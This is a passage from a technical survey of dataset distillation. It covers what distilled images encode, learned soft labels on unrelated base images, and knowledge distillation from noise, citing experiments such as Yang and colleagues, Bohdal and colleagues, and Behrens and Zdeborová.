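The clarity and content of distilled images also depend on the network used to make them. Images made with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, were murky and covered the least of the real data when measured with other models. With hard labels and optimisation that started from noise, they gave only 6.1% accuracy. The earlier work on self-supervised models found that images transferred best between models that gave similar results for which photographs were most alike. An image that works for several networks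 may therefore only reflect what those networks have in common.

At ImageNet's scale, natural images no longer seem to hurt accuracy. With 50 images per class, drifting that started from RDED's stitched photographs raised accuracy from 33.8% to 41.1%. CaO₂, which takes its images from a generator trained on ImageNet, reached 44.3%.

### How trained networks classify distilled images

It is easier to measure whether a network recognises a distilled image than whether a person does. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual procedure by training four types of network on the real photographs of CIFAR-10 and testing them on distilled images. They used 100 images, ten per class, from each of four methods: gradient matching, distribution matching, trajectory matching and BPTT, which descends from the original algorithm and differentiates through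 the whole inner training run.

Networks trained on real data classified most of the distilled images correctly. In one training run, accuracy reached 100% on the images from BPTT and trajectory matching within 150 steps, and about 70 to 80% on those from the other two methods. Distilled images that mean little to a person can therefore contain patterns that networks also learn in ordinary training. For BPTT there may also be a simpler explanation, because Yang and colleagues made those images by modifying real photographs, and some of the original content may have survived.

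Even so, distilled images differ from photographs in ways that affect training. Pixel values in photographs lie between 0 and 1, but some in the distilled images fell outside that range. When Yang and colleagues clipped the BPTT images by setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, the accuracy of networks trained on them fell from 58% to 44%.

Distilled images don't combine well with real ones. Adding between 2 and 50 real photographs per class to the ten distilled images lowered accuracy in some cases, whereas a network trained only on real photographs improved steadily as their number grew. The same pattern appeared on two other datasets and with two newer methods. A likely reason is that the distilled images were optimised for the training steps they produce together, and adding real images changes those steps.

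Drifting shows even more clearly that a trained network's ability to recognise an image is a poor guide to what a new network can learn from it. Cazenavette and colleagues replaced the pyramid with raw pixels and tested the distilled images in two ways. First, they used a trained network's features to give each real test image the class of the nearest distilled one. Accuracy hardly changed, from 69.9% with the pyramid to 69.2% with raw pixels. Then they trained a new network from scratch on the distilled images with hard labels, and its accuracy fell from 21.3% to 3.3%.

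### Signs of early training

Yang and colleagues next tested whether training on distilled images resembles training on a small part of the real data or training on all of it and stopping early. They trained 520 networks on random subsets of 0.5% to 5% of the data and chose those whose accuracy was within one percentage point of a network trained on distilled images. They compared these with networks trained on all the data but stopped at about the same accuracy, which they reached after 35 to 130 steps, depending on the distillation method.

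For all four methods, networks trained on distilled data agreed with early-stopped networks on more test images than they did with networks trained on a subset of the data. The accuracies matched, so the difference in agreement came from which images the networks misclassified and which wrong labels they predicted. Early stopping also gave a closer match than weight decay, which keeps weights small.

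Yang and colleagues trained a network on real data and measured, during training, how sharply its loss on distilled images curved as the weights changed. For images distilled by BPTT and trajectory matching, the curvature rose and then dropped to almost nothing within about one and a half passes through the data, which suggests that further training on those images would have changed the network little. The measurements for gradient and distribution matching fluctuated too much to support a conclusion.

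Recent theory gives one reason why distilled images might contain information from early rather than late in training. Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations*, analysed a two-layer network. Each input has d numbers, but the right answer depends on only r combinations of them, with r much smaller than d. They split training into two stages and distilled a separate dataset for each.

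In the first stage, the network's first layer takes one step, and gradient matching adjusts the synthetic inputs. Kinoshita and colleagues prove that a random starting input x₀ turns into a multiple of

H x₀,

plus smaller terms, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the function that the network has to learn. This matrix keeps only the r directions that matter, so the distilled input loses almost everything irrelevant to the task. The number of inputs needed grows roughly as r², and if r is 1, a single input can be enough.

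Suppose the images have four pixels and the answer is (β·x)², where β is the pattern (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), a bright diagonal on a dark background. Multiplying the starting image x₀ by the matrix H then gives β scaled by twice the inner product of β and x₀. If x₀ is the smudge (0.2, 0.5, −1.6, −0.7), that inner product is 0.3 and the result is (0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 0.3), a faint copy of the diagonal. If the answer depended on several patterns, the distilled image would be a mixture of them, in proportions set by the random starting image, and a person might recognise none of them.

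The second stage sets the last layer by keeping the synthetic inputs fixed and storing the information in their labels. Kinoshita and colleagues describe this stage as specific to the architecture, while the first dataset is also useful for other tasks that depend on the same directions. They connect their result to Yang and colleagues' findings about early training. Their proof also averages over many random starting weights in the first stage, which separates the task's structure from effects specific to any one network. This supports part of the many-networks hypothesis, but for a simple network with Gaussian noise as input, so it doesn't show that the same process would make pictures of hyenas clearer.

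### Tracing what one distilled image teaches

Neither people nor trained networks can say directly what a distilled image will teach a new network. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) still lists the lack of interpretability as one of the field's main challenges. Yang and colleagues approached the problem through influence functions, which measure how much one training example changes a network's loss on one test example. Let θ be the weights after training on all the distilled images, and θ₋d the weights after training on all of them except image d. The influence of d on a test image t is

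L(t, θ₋d) − L(t, θ).

If the loss on a photograph of a yellow car is 0.9 when the network is trained without the distilled image and 0.4 when it is trained with it, the influence is 0.5. A negative influence would mean that the distilled image raised the loss. For large datasets, researchers usually approximate influence to avoid retraining the network for every example, but the approximation can be unreliable. Yang and colleagues had only 100 distilled images, so they could retrain the network for each one and get exact values.

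They then ranked the real test photographs by how much each distilled image influenced them. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe the photographs, and looked for attributes that recurred near the top of the rankings. Two BPTT images and one from trajectory matching mostly influenced photographs of yellow cars. Others most influenced photographs of aeroplanes parked on a runway, jets in the sky, or frogs against a muddy or dark background. These attributes go beyond the class label, and a person couldn't have seen them in the distilled images.

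The rankings were fairly stable. Training with another random seed gave highly correlated influences, and adding a distilled image to 100 real photographs instead of to the other distilled images gave moderately high correlations. Yang and colleagues found no strong evidence that the distilled images helped a model learn about other classes more than real photographs do. Sucholutsky and Schonlau used single images to help a model learn about several digits, but their labels were learned, while the labels in this test were fixed.

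The evidence that individual distilled images have particular meanings is weaker. Yang and colleagues chose the attributes after looking at influential photographs, then picked the distilled images that best matched an attribute. With 100 images and many possible attributes, some good matches would appear by chance. The method also identifies which test photographs benefit from a distilled image, but not which pixels are responsible. So an analyst can find out something about what a network learns from an image, but only by training networks with and without it.

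### Whether the recognisable part does the teaching

Even if a person recognises a pineapple in a distilled image, the network may learn from something else in it. The clipping experiment gives the most direct evidence on this. A screen can't display values below 0 or above 1, so unless software rescales the image first, a viewer sees roughly the clipped version. Networks trained on that version still reached 44% accuracy, so the visible range contained much of what they needed, but removing the values outside it lowered accuracy by 14 points.

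In the pyramid experiments, images full of high-frequency patterns worked nearly as well as realistic ones for training a linear probe on the model used to make them, so recognisable shapes were hardly needed. Clearer images worked far better for other models and for networks trained from scratch, so it seems to be mostly the large shapes a person can recognise that transfer.

Distilled images can affect training differently from real images that resemble them. Yang and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between a distilled image's influence on a photograph and the similarity of the two images' features in a trained network, although the photographs it influenced most tended to look more like it. In the work on self-supervised models, Cazenavette and colleagues replaced each distilled image with the real photograph whose features were closest, and average accuracy on ImageNet dropped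 from 67.9% to 53.2%. When they plotted the features for ten kinds of fruit, the distilled images usually lay at the edge of their class or outside it, far from the typical examples. They suggest that the images exaggerate whatever distinguishes a class from the others. If so, a distilled pineapple may be recognisable but train a classifier mainly through features that are weaker in real pineapples.

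In one case, the visible content did give a useful warning. The Spawrious dataset contains photographs of four dog breeds. Each breed has its own background in the training set, such as snow for labradors, and the backgrounds are different in the test set. Linear probes trained on all the real data got 78.1% right with DINO-v2 but only 35.8% with MoCo-v3, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The images distilled with DINO-v2 showed abstract but recognisable dogs, while those distilled with MoCo-v3 showed almost nothing recognisable except the backgrounds. A viewer could have guessed from the MoCo-v3 images that the classifier would rely on backgrounds. But Cazenavette and colleagues already knew which model had failed, and they present the images only as a clue to why it failed.

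Labels complicate this further, because many large-scale methods pair their images with soft labels from a trained network. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024) found that randomly chosen real photographs with such labels did about as well as leading distillation methods on ImageNet. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically by training the same type of network with hard labels, with one fixed soft label per image, and with a new soft label for every randomly altered copy of an image. The table gives some of their results for 50 images per class.

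| Images | Hard labels | One soft label each | New soft label for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised against a trained classifier (SRe2L) | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |
| Made by an image generator (D4M) | 21.6% | 44.3% | 58.1% |
| Stitched from real patches (RDED) | 38.5% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Random real photographs | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |

With hard labels, the choice of images changed accuracy by almost 29 points, and RDED was the only one of the five large-scale methods tested that reliably beat random photographs. With a new soft label for every copy, the difference shrank to less than six points, and RDED did worse than random photographs. SRe2L's images gave 52.6% accuracy with soft labels but only 9.8% with hard labels, so most of what was learned came from the network that supplied the soft labels rather than from information about ImageNet's classes in the images.

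Dey and colleagues limit this conclusion to images that resemble real ones, and say that it doesn't mean Gaussian noise would be enough.

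## Unrelated images with learned labels

In *Flexible Dataset Distillation*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2020) start with a few ordinary pictures, called base images, and optimise only their soft labels. They call this label distillation. The base images can come from a different dataset than the one the network is learning to classify. With the right labels, pictures of English letters can train a network to recognise Japanese characters.

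The optimiser has far fewer numbers to adjust when it changes labels than when it changes pixels. Ten labels for a ten-class task contain only 100 values in total.

### The method

The method needs a large set of real, correctly labelled images from the target task, but only for learning the labels.

1. Choose the base images at random. Give each one a label that spreads its weight evenly over the target classes, and start a network from random weights.
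2. Take one training step on a batch of base images with their current labels.
3. Measure the network's loss on a batch of real images from the target task.
4. Work backwards through the training step to find how that loss would change if each label value changed slightly. Move the labels in the direction that lowers the loss, and rescale each one so that it is still a set of probabilities.
5. Train the network a little further on the base images, then go back to step 2.
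6. When the network stops improving on the target task, replace it with a new one that has fresh random weights, but keep the labels.

With so few training images, a network overfits within a few hundred steps. Because of the resets in step 6, the labels have to work for many sets of starting weights, both early and late in training, instead of continuing to adapt to that one overfitted network.

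The learned labels are less sensitive to changes in training than the first distilled images were. On MNIST, training for 50 steps fewer or 100 steps more than planned hardly changed the accuracy. By contrast, when Bohdal and colleagues shuffled images made with the original distillation algorithm within each pass, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 50.2%.

A second version of the method computes the network's last layer directly, with a formula called ridge regression, instead of training it step by step. This made the label updates less noisy and usually gave better results across datasets.

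### What a label learns

We can work out exactly how a label changes in a network with one layer and one output, which turns w·x into a probability with the sigmoid function σ. Let b be a base image with learned label q, let x be a target image whose true label y is 0 or 1, and let α be the step size.

1. Training on the base image changes the weights from w to w′ = w − α(σ(w·b) − q)b.
2. Raising q by a small amount therefore changes w′ by that amount times αb.
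3. After the step, the network's prediction on the target image is p = σ(w′·x). The gradient of its loss with respect to w′ is (p − y)x.
4. Multiplying the two effects gives the gradient on the label, α(p − y)(x·b).

The gradient for the learned label is the step size times the prediction error on the target image times the inner product of the two images. For example, if the step size is 0.1, the prediction is 0.5, the target's true label is 1 and the inner product is 2, the gradient is 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −0.1. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so the learned label rises. If the true label were 0, the gradient would be 0.1 and the learned label would fall. If the inner product were zero, the learned label wouldn't change, however wrong the prediction was.

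Over many target images, a base image's label gains weight for the classes the image resembles, especially those the network still gets wrong. For example, the Japanese character *ya* has no English equivalent, but it looks a bit like both X and R. Bohdal and colleagues suggest that a network could learn to recognize it from images of Xs and Rs whose labels each give some weight to *ya*.

They checked this explanation by adding up the images of English letters in proportion to their learned weights for each target class. Some of the resulting pictures looked like the right Japanese character or digit. The match is only rough, because a deep network does more than add up images.

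The base images don't have to resemble the target individually, as long as the right combination of them exists. Take three images with four pixels each: a bright top row (1, 1, 0, 0), a bright left column (1, 0, 1, 0) and a single bright corner (1, 0, 0, 0). Give them the labels −0.5, −0.5 and 2. A linear model that starts from zero and takes one step of size 1 on all three, with squared loss, gets the weights (1, −0.5, −0.5, 0). It outputs 1 for the diagonal (1, 0, 0, 1) and −1 for the diagonal (0, 1, 1, 0), although none of the training images shows a diagonal. Without the corner image, no labels would separate the two diagonals, because the row and the column each overlap both diagonals in exactly one pixel.

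Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020), in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, give the general condition for ridge regression. Labels can reproduce a linear classifier exactly if its weights are a weighted sum of the base images. So 784 MNIST-sized images are enough for any linear classifier, provided none is a weighted sum of the others. Images of random static almost always meet this condition. As with Wang and colleagues' one-pixel images, all the information about the task is then in the labels.

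Nguyen and colleagues also computed the best labels with a single formula instead of optimising them gradually, which is possible because predictions in ridge regression depend linearly on the labels. When they used a kernel derived from a deep network, 500 CIFAR-10 images with these labels gave 69.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Results across datasets

The table gives test accuracies for the ridge regression version of label distillation. The number of images is the total, not the number per class.

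| Base images | Target task | Chance | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English letters | digits (MNIST) | 10% | 56.1% | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| English letters | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| Birds | animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 26.5% | 32.2% | 38.5% |
| English letters | 49 Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-49) | about 2% | 10.5% | 20.9% | 24.7% |

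None of these networks trained on images from the target task. A network trained on the base images with their ordinary labels scored at chance on the target task, so the above-chance accuracy came from the learned labels. In the last row, training on ten images was enough to beat chance on a task with 49 classes.

The accuracies are still far below those from full training. But on CIFAR-10, ten bird photographs with learned labels gave 26.5%, slightly more than ten CIFAR-10 images with learned labels (25.1%) and about twice as much as those images with their true labels (13.4%). With 100 images, the CIFAR-10 images did better than the birds, at 37.9% against 32.2%.

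The choice of letters also mattered little. Five random sets of 100 letters gave between 81.7% and 83.4% accuracy on digits. The labels also worked for other types of network, though less well. Labels learned with AlexNet for 100 bird photographs gave 35.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when used to train AlexNet, 29.8% with LeNet and 23.5% with ResNet-18.

### How related the images have to be

Bohdal and colleagues say that the two datasets should be related, because a deep network has to learn useful features as well as a final classifier, and it learns those features from the base images. Features learned from handwriting would probably work badly on photographs. This argument is reasonable, but their four dataset pairs don't test it, since each matches handwriting with handwriting or photographs with photographs.

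SecDD, the scheme for hiding training data from eavesdroppers, drops this requirement and allows noise or unrelated pictures as base images. Sucholutsky and Schonlau cite Bohdal and colleagues' results in support, but those results are for related datasets. SecDD's task is also easier, because it makes labels for one network with known starting weights, whereas label distillation has to make labels that work for any starting weights. Even a network with random weights responds to noise in a particular way, and an optimiser with access to the weights can exploit this.

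If SecDD's noise images stayed fixed, 100 label values were enough to reach over 95% accuracy on MNIST. That would be remarkably high compared with the 56% from ten English letters, and Sucholutsky and Schonlau say that fixed images may require larger training sets. They report no accuracy for unrelated pictures.

Shoshani, Gabay and Hoshen (2026) provide better evidence on relatedness in *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB*. They wanted to send a new task to a remote computer that already stores the 14.2 million photographs of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. They trained a classifier on the new task, used it to label the stored photographs, and kept the 1% on which it was most confident. They then sent only a list of those photographs and one hard label for each, 85 to 206 kilobytes in total.

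A second network trained on these photographs reached 82.5% accuracy on 200 bird species and 96.9% on flowers. It reached only 18.2% on microscope images of blood cells, where the first classifier had scored 99.1%. The method worked well only where the collection contained pictures similar to those being classified.

For blood cells, choosing the photographs on which the classifier was least confident raised accuracy to 59.3%. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that these photographs contain unusual textures and so resemble medical images more than clear pictures of everyday objects do. If so, images can be related in ways that depend little on what they show. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, though, because the second network started from pre-trained weights and the choice of photographs also contained information about the task.

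### How much soft labels contribute to distillation

Most distillation methods also change the images, which makes it harder to tell how much of their success comes from the labels. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* found that random ImageNet photographs with a trained network's soft labels could match optimised images. With 50 photographs per class, the soft labels raised accuracy from 20.4% to 47.9%. SRe2L's optimised images gave 46.8%, even with 300 soft labels per image.

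The result was different on small datasets. The optimised pixels clearly mattered on CIFAR-10 with one image per class, where random photographs with soft labels gave 21.1% accuracy, less than half of what trajectory matching gave with only hard labels.

*DD-Ranking* (2025) later found much the same split when it compared distilled images with random real ones under the same training procedure. On ImageNet, with ten images per class, all seven distillation methods did worse than random photographs, by 0.4 to 15.6 points. On CIFAR-10, trajectory matching beat random images by 30.9 points, and DATM, a version that learns soft labels together with the images, beat them by 35.1.

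*Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) looked at methods that make images and then have a trained network label them. Random photographs with soft labels beat all of these methods on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but lost to them on Tiny-ImageNet and on ImageWoof, a set of dog-breed images.

DATM learns images and labels together. To test whether this produces better images, Dey and colleagues replaced its learned labels on Tiny-ImageNet. With ten images per class and hard labels, DATM's images gave 19.3% accuracy, compared with 6.9% for random photographs. When both sets had soft labels from the same trained network, the scores were 28.4% and 26.1%. DATM's images were better, but good labels made up for most of the difference.

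Dey and colleagues' warning about noise seems justified. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) reports that training on pure noise with a trained network's soft labels gave 0.5% accuracy on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. The random photographs in these comparisons came from the dataset, so they already showed the kinds of object the network had to classify.

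Another disagreement is whether useful soft labels have to come from a trained network. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* kept random Tiny-ImageNet photographs fixed and optimised their labels directly. With one image per class, the learned labels were most similar to those of a network stopped after about 13 passes through the data, close to the best stopping point of 11 passes. The researchers conclude that such a network's knowledge is necessary for informative labels.

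That conclusion seems too strong. With one image per class, the learned labels gave 13.5% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for the averaged labels of ten trained networks, so the learned labels must have contained something that the networks' labels didn't. With ten images per class, the learned labels were most similar to the networks' labels from about the 25th pass, although the best stopping point was around the 50th. The optimiser also got its information from the real images and their true labels, not from a trained network.

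### Inspecting the images without the labels

Someone who looks only at the images can't tell which task a network will learn from them. The same 500 images of English letters can train a network to read English letters, digits or Japanese characters, depending on the labels.

A network can even learn to recognise something that none of its training images show. In another experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* removed every image of one class but kept the weight the other images' soft labels gave it. Accuracy on the missing class fell only a little. The researchers then did the reverse, keeping the class's images and their labels but setting its weight to zero in the labels of all other images. With one image per class, the network never recognised the class, and it only began to catch up at 50 images per class.

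Bohdal and colleagues suggest a use for label distillation that they describe as speculative. A company could send its users a set of public images, and each user could learn labels for them from private data and send back only the labels. Inspecting the images would be pointless, because every user's training set would contain the same harmless pictures and everything specific to the user would be in the labels.

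Reading the labels as well would help, since an image of an X whose label is split between several Japanese characters is plainly not meant to teach English letters. Adding up the images in proportion to their labels can also give a rough picture of what the network will learn. This sum is only a clue for a deep network, but for a linear model that starts from zero and takes one training step, it is exactly what the model learns, up to a scale factor, even if the images are random noise.

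## Noise and unrelated images labelled by a trained network

Label distillation needs real images of the target task, but a trained network can take their place. Once a network (the teacher) has learned to recognize digits, we can feed it any picture, record its output, and use the picture and output as a training example for another network (the student). The picture doesn't have to contain anything about digits, because the knowledge is in the teacher's output.

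Network distillation usually reuses the teacher's training images. Those images are sometimes private or lost, so researchers have tried substitutes, including pure noise. In most of these experiments, the student copies the teacher's scores for the task's classes rather than auxiliary outputs that don't correspond to any class.

A teacher network computes each label from the image using its weights. Labels assigned by coin toss don't depend on the image, so a network trained on them learns nothing about new images.

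### Recovering a linear teacher

Suppose the teacher is a linear model with two inputs and the weights (2, −1). We draw two random inputs and record its outputs. For (0.3, 0.8) the output is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and for (−0.5, 0.4) it is −1 − 0.4 = −1.4. If the student's unknown weights are a and b, matching both outputs requires

0.3a + 0.8b = −0.2

−0.5a + 0.4b = −1.4.

Doubling the second equation and subtracting it from the first gives 1.3a = 2.6, so a is 2 and b is −1. Two meaningless inputs were enough to recover the teacher's weights exactly, so the student now gives the same output as the teacher on every possible input.

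Ordinary training finds the same solution. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proves this for a linear classifier that starts from zero weights and trains on the teacher's probabilities in very small steps. If there are at least as many examples as values in each input, the student ends up with the teacher's exact weights. The inputs only have to come from a continuous distribution, so 784 noise images of MNIST's size are enough, as they were with optimised labels.

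With fewer examples, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Trained on (0.3, 0.8) alone, it learns the weights (−0.08, −0.22). These give the right output for that input, but −0.08 for the input (1, 0), where the teacher's output is 2. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) restates the result for a student with other starting weights, where training closes only the part of the gap between the student's and teacher's weights that lies within the span of the data.

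With enough noise images, a single training step gives the student a rough copy of the teacher's weights. In a linear student that starts from zero, each image x adds η(w*·x)x to the weights, where η is the learning rate and w* is the teacher's weights. If the pixels are independent, with mean zero and the same variance σ², the random variation averages out over many images, and the mean of (w*·x)x approaches σ²w*, a multiple of the teacher's weights. If the labels were coin tosses instead, the mean update would approach zero.

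We learn much less about the weights if we record only the sign of each output. Both signs in the example are negative, which fits the weights (2, −1) but also fits (−0.5, −1), whose outputs are −0.95 and −0.15. These two models give opposite signs on the input (1, 0), where the first outputs 2 and the second −0.5. The two recorded signs narrow the direction of the weights only to a range of about 108 degrees. They don't limit the size of the weights at all, since (20, −10) gives the same signs as (2, −1) on every input. More inputs would narrow the range of directions, and the size doesn't affect which class the model picks, so a student can still learn to classify from signs, though it needs many more signs than exact outputs.

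Probabilities preserve the size of a logit as well as its sign. The sigmoid function turns logits of −0.2 and −1.4 into probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.20, and inverting it recovers the logits. With more than two classes, softmax probabilities preserve the differences between the logits, which are all that classification requires.

### Random black-and-white images

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, tried this with deep networks. They trained a small image network, the teacher, on each of four datasets. They then generated 600,000 images by making each pixel black or white at random, with the chance of white ranging from 1% to 91% across ten equal groups of images. The teacher supplied ten probabilities for every image, and a student with the same architecture trained on the images and probabilities for 50 passes. The table gives the students'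 accuracy on real images, which they never trained on, and the number of noise images for which the teacher gave the rarest class the highest probability.

| Teacher's task | Teacher | Student | Noise images in the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 95.9% | 198 |
| KMNIST | 94.8% | 81.2% | 272 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.2% | 75.3% | 12 |
| notMNIST (letters A to J in many typefaces) | 88.6% | 10.5% | 3,950 |

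The teachers' outputs were very unevenly spread over the classes, so Roberts and colleagues gave the rare classes more weight in training. On Fashion-MNIST, the teacher ranked "sneaker" highest for only 12 of the 600,000 images, and the student mistook many sneakers and ankle boots for sandals. But uneven outputs can't explain the failure on notMNIST, where the spread was the most even of the four, yet the student put nearly every letter in the same class.

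Roberts and colleagues suggest measuring a dataset's complexity by the ratio of the student's accuracy to the teacher's. By that measure, notMNIST would be far more complex than Fashion-MNIST, although the teacher's accuracy was only 3.5 points lower on notMNIST. The ratio probably depends at least as much on how well the noise suits the task as on the dataset's complexity.

A smaller run on MNIST compared types of noise, with about 60,000 images and ten passes.

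| Noise | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform (every shade of grey equally likely) | 11.7% |
| Gaussian | 68.8% |
| Gumbel (a lopsided bell curve) | 70.0% |
| Independent black or white pixels | 76.6% |
| Ising model | 98.0% |

The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, makes neighbouring pixels tend to match, so the images contain patches instead of fine speckle. The student did better with these images than with 600,000 images of independent pixels. Roberts and colleagues think this is because real images also have this spatial correlation. They also varied the strength of the correlation from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy was highest at 0.3 for MNIST, KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and at 0.8 for notMNIST, so the best setting depends on the task.

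Spatial correlation doesn't explain the rest of the table, because the other four types have none and still range from 11.7% to 76.6%. Contrast may be part of the reason, since black-or-white pixels have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.29 for grey pixels drawn uniformly between black and white.

The near-chance result for uniform noise also doesn't hold in general. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, got 96.5% accuracy on MNIST using only 20,000 images of uniform noise and the teacher's hard labels. They used a different network and training procedure, which evidently matter a lot.

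Uniform noise did much worse on most other tasks. Vo and colleagues report 55.1% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10. Noise gave only 42.1% on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, so task difficulty isn't the only factor. They also examined the internal features of a CIFAR-10 teacher and found that the noise images formed one tight cluster, far from any real photographs. The teacher's outputs for such images contain little information about how it would classify a photograph of a horse.

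To get more varied images, the researchers drew grids of random noise from 1 × 1 up to 32 × 32 cells, enlarged them all to the same size and blended them, which produced large blobs as well as fine grain. This change alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 59 points. Their full method also warps the images, combines them along irregular borders and adjusts them to be more distinct from each other. It reached 83.4%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

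### Clothing with digit labels

A network can also learn to recognize digits from pictures of clothing. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on MNIST to 99.1% accuracy and ran it on the training images of Fashion-MNIST. Wallace labelled each picture with only the highest-scoring digit, so a dress might be labelled 8. A new network trained on these pictures and labels got 91.0% of real MNIST digits right. Rescaling the clothing pictures to MNIST's average brightness and contrast raised this to 94.5%.

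These labels are nonsense to a person, but they depend on whatever strokes and edges the teacher uses to tell digits apart, and clothing pictures contain enough of these for a student to learn them too. Wallace ran the test as part of a critique of work by Ilyas and colleagues on networks that learn from mislabelled photographs. Their reply, published with Wallace's article, gave much the same explanation.

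Some sets of unrelated images work much better than others. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) trained a small MNIST teacher to about 97% accuracy and used its outputs to train two students. The student trained on abstract computer-generated patterns reached 92.9% accuracy on digits, while the one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs reached only 38.8%. The teacher had assigned the photographs to only a few of the ten digits, but the patterns to all ten.

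They found the same with a CIFAR-10 teacher. The table gives its students' accuracy and a measure of how evenly the teacher's top classes were spread over the training images, from 0 (only one class came up) to 1 (every class came up equally often).

| Training images | Student's accuracy | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 0.999 |
| Computer-generated patterns | 94.0% | 0.939 |
| Photographs of food | 93.2% | 0.711 |
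| Overlapping shapes in plain colours | 92.1% | 0.801 |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.4% | 0.116 |

The aircraft photographs are the only images in the table, apart from CIFAR-10 itself, that clearly show one of the task's classes, yet the student learned almost nothing from them. The teacher classified nearly all of them as aeroplanes, so its outputs provided almost no information about the other nine classes. When Frank and Davis made small changes to the photographs that pushed the teacher's outputs towards other classes, the student's accuracy rose to 88.1%. An even spread across classes isn't the only factor, though, since the food images gave slightly better results than plain shapes despite a less even spread.

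Variety within each class also matters. The computer-generated patterns gave 94.0% only when the training procedure kept distorting and blending them, so that the teacher produced outputs for new images throughout. With the same 50,000 patterns left unaltered, the student reached 31.8%. Frank and Davis compare this to recording a sound wave, where too few measurements leave its shape uncertain. Other images can work, but they require more measurements than the original training images.

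Soft labels helped more with unfamiliar images than with familiar ones. Replacing the teacher's soft labels with hard ones lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 91.7% for the abstract patterns, but made no real difference for CIFAR-10's own images. A photograph of a cat tends to have a clear top class, but most of what a network can learn from an abstract pattern may be in the scores of the other classes.

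### When the outputs pin down the teacher

A student that matches its teacher on every possible input also copies whatever the teacher has memorised. Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with random inputs and random labels, which a teacher can only memorise. They gave a student the teacher's soft labels for some of the memorised examples and tested it on the rest. The random labels are independent of each other, so any success on the rest must come from information about the teacher.

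A linear teacher with two classes can memorise up to about 2d random examples, where d is the number of values in each input, and a student can recover the teacher from its logits on d of them. With 1,600 values per input, for example, a teacher can memorise 2,400 examples. A student trained on the logits for 80% of them has 1,920, which is enough to recover the teacher's weights. It then classifies the other 480 examples correctly, although it never trained on them and no pattern in the data predicts their labels. If the teacher had memorised only 1,600 examples, 80% would be 1,280, too few to determine all the weights, and the student's accuracy on the rest would be between chance and perfect.

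When the student trains on probabilities instead of logits, the result also depends on the temperature, τ. This is a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10 they become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and at 0.1 the first is above 0.9999. A very low temperature turns a soft label into a hard one and discards nearly everything about the teacher except its top class. A moderately high temperature penalises the student for small errors in all the scores, not just the top one. At an extremely high temperature, the probabilities are practically equal and the information is lost again.

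Behrens and Zdeborová show the effect of temperature with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They stopped the teacher's training when it had memorised its 3,830 sums but could not yet do others. At a temperature of 10, students trained on enough of these sums got all the remaining memorised ones right, but did as badly as the teacher on sums outside its training set. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher had little effect, and students given enough examples learned the general rule and did better than the teacher. Soft labels can therefore pass on a teacher's failure to generalise as well as the answers it memorised.

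In some settings, when the networks had a hidden layer, giving the student more examples at first lowered its accuracy on items the teacher had memorised but the student hadn't trained on. With still more examples, accuracy suddenly jumped to 100%. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the student can fit its data either by memorising the soft labels one by one or by matching the teacher's whole function, which it manages only when the examples determine that function.

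Much of the information was in parts of the labels that a reader would probably skip. Setting the smallest values in each soft label to zero made students worse at recovering the missing items. Removing all the examples of one class did less damage than removing that class's entries from the labels of examples from other classes.

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested GPT-2, an early language model. The teacher memorised 6,000 random sequences of three numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the remaining sequences correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A search of a student's training data would not have found those remaining sequences. The students started from GPT-2's pre-trained weights, and none recovered the teacher completely. Behrens and Zdeborová caution that their data are synthetic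 and their networks mostly small, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger networks.

### How many outputs a deep network needs

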